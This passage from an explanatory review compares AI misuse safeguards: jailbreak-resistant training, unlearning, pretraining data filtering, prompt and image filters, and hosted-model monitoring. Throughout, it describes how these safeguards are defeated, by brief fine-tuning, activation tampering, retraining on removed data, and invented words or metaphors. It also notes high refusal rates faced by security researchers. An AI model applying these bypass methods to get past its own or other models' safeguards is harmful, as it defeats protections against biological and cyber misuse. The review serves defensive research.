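JPU therefore looks for new routes throughout training. It keeps a pool of 200 attack prompts, selects those that the current model doesn't reliably refuse and makes variations of them. It then traces which connections contribute most to an agreeable opening word, leaves out those that matter for ordinary text and trains the rest with

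loss = refusal loss + 4 × distance from safe activations + ordinary loss on harmless text

Despite its name, JPU trains the model to refuse and to process attacks the way it processes safe requests, and its loss function does not require the model to forget anything.

The main test used about 70,000 jailbreak prompts. The first two columns of the table give attack success rates, and the last two give the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model refused.

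| Method | Attacks, Llama-2-7B | Attacks, Llama-3-8B | False refusals, Llama-2-7B | False refusals, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.2 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| Circuit breaking | 11.2 | 14.8 | 29.8 | 5.6 |
| CKU, an earlier unlearning method | 8.2 | 14.1 | 25.6 | 5.1 |
| JPU | 4.4 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 1.6 |

JPU was the best method in all four columns, but it stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that had worked on Llama-3-8B. Circuit breaking stopped about a tenth of them, far fewer than in Zou and colleagues' own tests. Different attack prompts and different versions of the edit could contribute to that gap.

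JPU adapts to attacks during training, which is different from facing an attacker who adapts to the finished model. Wang and colleagues prepared the large test set in advance, and five of its six attack families also supplied prompts for training. The one family not used in training succeeded only 3.2% of the time on Llama-2-7B, which is encouraging. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they ran the optimised attacks again on the edited model, and they report no retraining test.

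### Knowledge returns after brief retraining

Several groups had already shown in 2024 that supposedly unlearned knowledge could return. Jang and colleagues' review of this work cites Łucki and colleagues, who restored removed capabilities by changing activations, among other methods. It also cites Doshi and Stickland, who found that different prompts or fine-tuning on unrelated material could reverse unlearning. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to test whether unlearning had removed information from the weights, and also recovered suppressed knowledge.

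In the broadest comparison, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (February 2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used eight methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tested each edited model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which included disturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the version of each model that best combined unlearning with general ability. The last column gives MMLU scores before any attack.

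| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 |
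| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 |

With circuit breaking, the best prompt attack raised the model's score by only two percentage points, but tampering raised it by 40, almost back to that of the unedited model. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help here, as the combination scored higher than RMU alone both before and after the attacks. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) resisted the attacks best, but the edited model could barely write fluently, scoring 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation and writing, compared with 0.78 for the unedited model.

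The attacks needed very little retraining. In one attack, a single training step on 64 texts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings goes up to 50 steps and 400 examples. Either amount is tiny compared with the training that gave the model its knowledge.

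Similar tests covered nine models that developers had trained to resist jailbreaks or to comply more readily. All the safety-trained models, including those with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, were vulnerable to tampering.

Fine-tuning results also help predict how well hosted models will resist prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 edited models. It also recovered at least as much as secret prompt attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. A developer who finds that fine-tuning recovers little can therefore be more confident that new prompts won't recover much either.

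### Where the knowledge was

A model can't learn hundreds of exam answers from one training step on 64 texts that mostly don't contain them. Most likely, the knowledge was still in the weights and retraining made it usable again. The best tampering attack raised the unedited model's score only from 70% to 71%, which supports this explanation. A stricter control would give the same retraining to a model that had never learned the material, because a model that has already learned the answers has less to gain from biology papers.

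Fine-tuning on unrelated text can have the same effect because an edit may be much simpler than the knowledge it blocks. RMU changes only three layers. Suppose it has in effect trained them to add noise to any text about building churches, with a strength of 20 times the text's resemblance to that subject. An article about a town hall might have a resemblance of 0.05, so it would get 1 unit of noise, making the model slightly worse at predicting the article's next words.

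Ordinary fine-tuning on the article reduces this error, and it can do so by lowering the noise strength from 20. If the strength falls to 2, a text entirely about churches gets only 2 units of noise, and the later layers may be able to process it again. Everything the model knew about churches then becomes available at once, though the article contained none of it. Learning the same facts from scratch would require texts that state them.

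This account fits several of the findings. It implies that biology papers should undo the edit faster than encyclopaedia articles, because they are more like the forbidden material, and Li and colleagues had trouble when they used such papers as harmless text. Suriyakumar and colleagues' analysis of image generators also predicts that an erased concept will return more strongly when the new material overlaps with it. But the account is simplified, and Che and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research.

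A model edited with RMU can pass a test that seems to show it has lost the knowledge. Li and colleagues, and later Jang and colleagues, trained small classifiers to find the correct answers in the edited models' activations, and recovered nothing useful. But if the edit scrambles the activations before the later layers can retrieve a fact, a classifier won't find the fact, even though the weights that store it haven't changed.

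Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models. If a customer's fine-tuning brings dangerous knowledge back, the company hosting the model can repeat the unlearning before it makes the customised model available. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because each user has a separate copy.

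## What changes if the model never learns the material?

Brief retraining can bring back knowledge that a developer has suppressed, because most of it is still in the weights. Pretraining data filtering tries to keep the model from ever storing the material, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model from the beginning. In image tests, Pham and colleagues found that learned inputs worked badly for characters that were rare in the training data, which suggests that missing knowledge is harder to get around than suppressed knowledge.

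O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the omitted material to the models trained without it.

### Filtering 410 million documents

The first of the filter's two stages is a blocklist. A language model read 15,231 papers on the subjects that WMDP's biology questions cover and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A second check reduced the list to 6,178 terms. This stage flagged any document that contained at least two of them, and the other 91.58% of the pretraining documents went straight into the training data.

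In the second stage, a classifier reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains the unwanted material. If the unwanted material were about church building, for example, the blocklist might flag every page that mentions a nave and a steeple, and the classifier would try to separate builders' manuals from concert reviews. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Their expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material on ordinary web pages. They set the threshold for removing a document at an estimated probability of 0.0105, just over 1%. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

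Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with more science and more questions with answers in the final phase of 50 billion. One model trained on unfiltered data. The "strong filter" model trained without any of the documents the blocklist flagged. This excluded 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining data as the strong filter model, but the classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%.

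### What the filtered models knew

Some questions on the WMDP exam can be answered without knowing the material. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare it with the others. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

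| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |

In the harder format, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because some of the remaining questions can also be answered by elimination. Unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the lower scores. When the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two percentage points and the gap stayed the same.

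The unfiltered model also had little biology knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.63% on the same multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues had a limited budget and trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full exam. A stronger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but worse on the separately rated answers. It also did better when the prompt included 16 worked examples of biology questions, while filtering did better on average against a computer-optimised string. Neither defence was clearly stronger against someone who can only send prompts.

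### 10,000 steps of retraining

The filtered models withstood retraining more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 24,453 papers about the forbidden subjects, going through the collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. By comparison, Che and colleagues had undone most unlearning methods with at most a few dozen steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, because those models had never learned the material and couldn't recover it from such articles.

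The filtered models resisted one attack less well than models that combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Their multiple-choice scores rose more when the attacker disturbed the activations directly. The same attack failed when the models rated each answer separately, so it may have helped them guess better rather than exposed any knowledge of biology.

Ten thousand steps is a long attack by the standards of this research, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs only about $50 in rented computing. They assume that the 17 hours on two processors reported in *Deep Ignorance* covered all four retraining runs. If it covered only one, the cost would be about $170.

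O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can run several thousand. They expect attackers to lack good training material instead, and point out that the WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, since the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database, and an attacker doesn't need to write an exam. But dangerous instructions would be harder to collect than these papers, which the exam's makers chose because they were fairly harmless.

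The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the excluded papers with wrong facts, then mixed the altered versions into the final phase of training. This slightly slowed retraining on one test but raised biology scores on most of the others. Even the false papers may have made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Information supplied in the prompt

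A model that was never trained on text about churches can still read a page about them if the user pastes it into the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer.

When given the abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read, and no filter could remove that ability without ruining the model. Models with circuit breaking did much worse when given the same abstract, because circuit breaking acts on whatever the model is processing, wherever it came from.

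Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models gave them protection that filtering lacked. The combined models resisted questions with the abstract supplied, prompts with 16 worked examples, and attacks that directly disturbed their activations. They may also have resisted retraining slightly better than models with filtering alone. But no model in the study, including the combined ones, withstood an attacker who first retrained it and then supplied the abstract. The likely reason is that retraining disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstract then provided information that filtering had kept out of the training data.

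O'Brien and colleagues argue that supplying a model with information adds little danger, because someone who can find a document can read it without the model's help. That is reasonable for a single abstract, but less convincing for a capable model that can search the web, combine twenty papers and explain the result to a beginner. The ability to use supplied information can also be useful on a hosted model, where the developer could leave the material out of training and let only trusted biologists connect the model to a library of restricted papers.

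### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, even if only one sentence contains the unwanted material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the relevant words. Their models were too small to have any dangerous knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

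The researchers first needed labels for individual tokens. They took a language model whose internal features others had already separated with a sparse autoencoder, found 600 features connected with medicine, and marked the tokens in sample documents that strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens with weaker signals, so that "insert the catheter" counted as a unit. They then trained a small classifier to mark the rest of the training data in the same way.

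Training minimises

loss = sum over all tokens of keep × −log(probability of the token)

where "keep" is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model therefore gets no practice in predicting medical words, although it still sees them as context for the words that follow. In a stricter version, a blank placeholder also replaces each medical token, so that the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a slowdown:

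slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and token filtering with placeholders caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

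The difference in behaviour is smaller than the figure of 7,000 suggests. Prediction improves slowly as computation increases, so a moderate loss of accuracy corresponds to a very large ratio of computation. The largest model also used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, so the estimate presumably extends the unfiltered models' trend well below the smallest model.

Other tests confirm that the models had very little medical knowledge. They scored near chance on two medical exams, and they answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model did. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

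Document filtering held up less well against retraining than O'Brien and colleagues' tests would suggest. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The version with placeholders needed 13 times as much as a model edited with the unlearning method RMU. The version that only skipped medical tokens in the loss needed 3 times as much as the RMU model, and the version trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much.

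### Training against the removed text

After filtering, the developer has a large pile of text that the model should not learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of it as a negative example. They again chose medicine as the target and removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens. Training on the remainder then proceeds normally, except that after every 50 steps the program takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical part of the removed text. In simplified form:

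ordinary step: new weights = weights − rate × slope of the loss on the filtered data

suppression step: new weights = weights + c × rate × slope of the loss on medical text

The multiplier c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. An ordinary step makes the text more predictable to the model, while a suppression step uses gradient ascent to make medical text less predictable. Gradient ascent did heavy damage when researchers used it to erase concepts from finished image generators. During pretraining, the 50 ordinary steps after each suppression step can repair much of the harm to other subjects.

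The table gives results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The first three columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting the correct answers to questions. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one did. RMU was used in addition to document filtering.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Retraining tokens |
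|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Undoing DETER took 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone. That ratio rose steadily with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters. RMU looked the most effective before the attack, but undoing it took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone.

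Glarou and Jaggi found another case of shallow suppression in their own method. Training programs maintain running averages of recent steps. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, the model seemed to become far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of retraining. Sharing the averages also made the model much worse at biology. DETER therefore keeps separate averages for the two kinds of steps.

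The 2.09 million tokens are equivalent to perhaps a few hundred research papers and make up 0.01% of the text the model was trained on. Every method in the study failed within the attacker's budget.

These numbers seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted attacks of up to 305 million tokens. The two studies probably measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and a model can improve quickly at that by learning vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specific questions, which require the facts. In Glarou and Jaggi's longest attacks, DETER's models still answered medical questions worse than document-filtered models after catching up on medical text, but no longer worse than token-filtered ones. The studies also used different subjects, filters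 and model sizes, so the gap doesn't have a single explanation.

### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that are trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by predicting hidden letters. Developers of biological models already use filtering as a safeguard. For example, they left viral material out of the training data for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

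The researchers trained models of the ESM-2 design with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. Filtered models were worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. Their results on other proteins hardly changed.

In a second task, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers scored how well each model's ranking of the mutations agreed with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but only by 0.071 when the filter had removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. The viral figures are averages, and the effect of filtering differed greatly between viruses, with most of the damage in predictions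 about retroviruses.

Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79 for the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case. This figure excludes the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable here because most protein sequences are public. Safeguards for these models may therefore have to restrict access to the data or the model.

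The compute needed for retraining rose steeply with model size, from 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to 14–24 at 3 billion (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). This is partly because larger models use more compute per token. But the larger protein models also needed more tokens as a share of their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed a smaller share. It is therefore too early to count on filtering becoming harder to undo as models grow.

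### Why skills may resist removal more than facts

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot removed this material from both the text the model learned from and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot kept the material on general coding.

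*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

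Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than removing the skill. By its own count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. A few months earlier, K3 had been the strongest open-weight model on such tasks, though far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A filtered model can therefore be much more dangerous than its unfiltered predecessor.

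One likely explanation is that finding a flaw in a program takes mostly the same abilities as repairing one. For both, the model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, try something and learn from the error message. The model learns all of this from ordinary programming material, and a developer who removed that material would no longer have a coding model. A fact is different because a model can't work it out from general ability. A model that has read nothing about churches might still design a passable steeple from what it knows about timber, wind and roofs, but it couldn't say which year a particular steeple burned down.

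O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from tendencies. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources, but a model needs no special knowledge to be willing to insult people or go along with a harmful request. They tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour, and was much easier to steer into it with examples in the prompt.

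The protein models also partly fit this explanation. When Maiwald and colleagues further trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations, it closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations. So a good part of the skill with viral mutations could come from data the filter had allowed. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, which suggests that the rest depended on viral data.

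However, Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't a clean test of the idea. Moonshot built it by training K3 further, so it presumably started with whatever K3 had learned about attacks, and the filter could affect only the later training. A model filtered from the beginning might have scored lower. A better test would remove a skill and a body of facts from the same model with equal thoroughness. Until such tests are done, the good results on biology and medicine exams are weak grounds for expecting filtering to work on hacking. They also don't show how much filtering would hinder a whole biological project, which takes planning and troubleshooting as well as facts.

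### Mistakes by the data filter

Like a prompt filter, a data filter blocks some harmless material and misses some harmful material. Nobody sees these mistakes as they happen, and no user complains when a document is wrongly removed.

O'Brien and colleagues accepted removing many harmless documents so that they would miss few dangerous ones. In tests, their blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but up to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share would be higher in ordinary web text, where far fewer documents concern dangerous biology. Setting the classifier's threshold at 0.5 would have removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents instead of 8.42%. By the classifier's estimate, about nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist removed were probably harmless.

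Adding the classifier at its strict setting didn't prevent odd mistakes. The two stages together removed a page about a basketball tournament that the organisers had cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics, and a question about protecting software from copying. General exam scores barely changed, but they wouldn't show gaps in the model's knowledge of, say, the economic history of the pandemic.

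Even short passages that a filter misses can do disproportionate harm. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from French phrases quoted in those pages. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their own token labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Image models have the same problem. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still generated some nudity even though its developers had filtered its training images.

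A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing far more data. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the legitimate subjects from what is left, though every model trained this way did somewhat worse in all areas. Wrong removals do more harm with DETER, because the program may then train the model against a harmless document.

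### Loss of nearby knowledge

Even a perfect filter would remove material that neighbouring subjects need. In DETER's results, document filtering was meant to leave biology alone, but it reduced the model's performance in biology by about a third as much as in medicine. Other subjects were barely affected. Token filtering gave the same ratio, and DETER reduced it to about a seventh.

A model that never learned the material could also be harder to control, since it may not recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others, though it may just have learned to refuse when the words were unfamiliar. The document-filtered model, however, refused non-medical questions almost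 as often as medical ones. All the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer couldn't easily have them refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

### Deciding before training

A developer can change a prompt filter in an afternoon, but a data filter has to be ready before pretraining, the longest and most expensive part of building a model. If the developer later finds that the data filter missed a subject, or that a new kind of misuse matters more, the only full remedy is to train again. O'Brien and colleagues paid $476,000 for the pretraining runs in their study, and their models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot filters only the later training, which avoids starting over but can't remove what the earlier model had learned.

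Filtering too much is easier to reverse than filtering too little, because the developer still has the removed text and can train the model on it later. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users a second version that has been retrained on the removed material. They estimate the extra training would be fairly cheap for the developer. An attacker who has the public weights and a similar collection of text could do the same training.

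## Which defence suits which setting, and do they work together?

Few studies test filters and edited models on the same prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that developed AdvUnlearn, did so in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took risks from the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies and sorted them into six categories and 14 subcategories, from explicit pornography to company logos and political metaphors.

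The researchers collected 12,251 prompts, had a language model rewrite them to bring out the risky content, and removed near-duplicates. They also dropped prompts that didn't produce that content in trials with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which left 6,432. Most of these ask openly for forbidden pictures. In some subcategories, a single keyword could detect about 90% of the prompts.

The generator made two pictures for every prompt, and the prompt counted as risky if a vision-language model detected the forbidden content in either one. The vision-language model was right about 91.8% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced forbidden content in four subcategories where the same test was used for the filters and the edits.

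| Defence | Where it acts | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6 | 85.2 | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 2.1 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.8 |
| NSFW-text-classifier | Prompt | 1.3 | 27.6 | 58.8 | 30.7 |
| NSFW image classifier | Finished picture | 17.2 | 83.7 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Q16 image classifier | Finished picture | 83.4 | 25.0 | 79.0 | 75.7 |
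| Safe Latent Diffusion | Sampling | 87.4 | 39.1 | 64.6 | 64.4 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Weights | 61.8 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 23.9 |
| MACE | Weights | 19.0 | 9.6 | 28.1 | 0.5 |
| TRCE | Weights | 3.2 | 29.9 | 15.7 | 5.9 |

No defence did best on every measure. TRCE, which works on both the text side and the image side of the network, nearly matched the prompt filters on pornography. MACE did better on terrifying content and political figures, and it cut violent pictures from 74.2% to 1.1%. But when the researchers used it against pornography, violence, disturbing content and crime together, it damaged ordinary pictures more than any other method did. On a score for how well pictures match their prompts, the unedited model got 31.0, TRCE 30.5 and MACE 25.1.

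Averaged over all 14 subcategories, 11.9% of prompts still produced a forbidden picture with the keyword list, 24.7% with the text classifier, and 51.0% and 66.2% with the two image classifiers. (The paper gives 17.0% for the text classifier, but its own figures for the subcategories average 24.7%.)

The keyword list had an unfair advantage, because Zhang and colleagues built it from the test prompts. For most subcategories they kept about 20 of the most common risky words, and for the rest they listed every politician, logo and cartoon character that the prompts named. The list includes "smoke", "bag", "power" and "Alice", so a filter using it would refuse many harmless requests. The test didn't measure these false positives, because all its prompts were risky.

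### Risks that erasure leaves out

Zhang and colleagues tested edits and guidance on only eight of the 14 subcategories, because existing methods target content with explicit visual elements. They left out borderline pornography, illegal trade, political metaphors, logos, and two catch-all subcategories for other disturbing and other illegal content.

Illegal trade is hard to remove from a model because only the combination of ordinary elements suggests a crime. A typical picture shows two people in a dark alley exchanging cash for a bag, and the developer can't erase alleys, cash or bags. A prompt filter can at least check the sentence that describes the deal. With the text classifier in place, 23.9% of illegal-trade prompts still produced a forbidden picture, compared with 52.6% without it.

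Some edits also failed on subjects that are easy to see. The RECE and SafetyDPO methods produced unusable models when used to erase cartoon characters or politicians. *T2ISafety* (Li et al.), a benchmark covering 15 image generators, likewise found that privacy protection varied a lot between models, even with concept erasure.

Developers seem to have focused their defences on pornography. The image generator PixArt produced explicit pornography for 20.8% of the prompts that requested it, but produced weapons and fighting for 92.8% of the prompts that requested those. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt's developers built protection against pornography into its weights.

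The benchmark doesn't show which defence is better against harmless-looking prompts, because Zhang and colleagues ran five attack programs against the filters but not against the edited models. Invented words got past the keyword list in many subcategories but did worst against the text classifier. Metaphors written by a language model worked better against that classifier.

### Hosted models

The developer of a hosted model controls the weights, the sampling and the filters, so it can use all the defences at once. Screening is quicker to update than the model itself. Anthropic could respond to the bypass of Fable 5 with a new classifier, whereas a new edit to the model means testing and releasing new weights.

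A hosted service can also keep records of what people try. At OpenAI, automated systems and human reviewers check past conversations, including those with its image generator, for signs of biological misuse, and the company suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. Someone who gets one forbidden answer can therefore lose access before getting another. Published attack success rates don't account for these suspensions, so they probably overstate what a persistent attacker can achieve with one account.

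OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 varied by subject, even though the same layers of defence covered every subject. Forbidden pictures got through at a rate of 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, more than five times the rate for sexual content. The overall rate was lower than the previous version's 1.64%, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI has since replaced that version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one in a million of those were forbidden and got through, that would be 4,000 a week.

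OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar mixture for the company's most advanced models: training the model to behave well, running it in closed environments, blocking requests and monitoring use. Anthropic's classifiers take the whole exchange and the model's activations as input. Moonshot, which releases its models' weights, removed cyberattack material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

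An image service can also leave the model's weights unchanged and steer the image during sampling. Safe Latent Diffusion uses one list of words to define unwanted content, detect it and steer the image away from it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) separates these tasks. At each denoising step, a program measures how well a possible correction matches the unsafe part of the prediction, and how much legitimate content the user asked for would also be removed. It then applies a strong correction, a milder one or none.

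The method can also be added to SAFREE, another form of guidance, which moves the embeddings of a prompt's words away from those of unwanted words. The table shows attack success rates for nudity, and the last column gives FID for ordinary pictures.

| Method | Weights edited? | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
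| Erased Stable Diffusion | Yes | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.4 |
| RECE | Yes | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.9 |
| SAFREE | No | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
| SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control | No | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 |

The method in the last row beats both edits, Erased Stable Diffusion and RECE, on every test without changing the model's weights. But those edits are older methods, and the comparison doesn't include stronger ones such as AdvUnlearn or OPSD-Erase. The last-row method is a serious alternative to editing on a hosted service, where users can't switch guidance off.

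### Wider access for vetted users

Security researchers often need answers that a developer wants to keep from criminals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many researchers had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A hosted service can relax a filter for one customer and leave it in place for everyone else. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI set its classifiers to refuse vetted defenders less often but still blocked requests for help with malicious activity such as stealing passwords.

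OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to do specialised security work and refuse less of it.

OpenAI measured how many advanced requests each version would carry out, such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into an attack.

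| Model | Filters on cybersecurity requests | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Yes | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | No | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | Not stated | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Not stated | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because the model itself refused nearly every request. The filters and the model's refusals mostly stopped the same requests. Daybreak Blue may still help with everyday defensive work, which this test doesn't cover. The filters may also matter when a jailbreak gets past the refusals.

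GPT-5.6 Sol had the skill despite its refusals. In a separate test of turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack, it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. OpenAI had trained the general model to hold back without removing the capability, but the company still needed a second set of weights to give vetted users what they wanted, as it would have if the capability had been missing.

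With wider access, part of the risk depends on who is using the model rather than what they ask it. An attacker might pass the checks under a false identity or break into an approved user's account. OpenAI verifies identities, has users sign legal statements and monitors what they do. It has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September 2026.

That same month, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A stolen account with wide access to such a model would be very valuable to an attacker.

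### Released models

Users can run an open-weight model without its filter, so only the protection in the weights remains. The developer also can't see the prompts, suspend an account or correct a mistake. For removing factual knowledge, filtering the pretraining data has held up better against retraining than editing the model afterwards.

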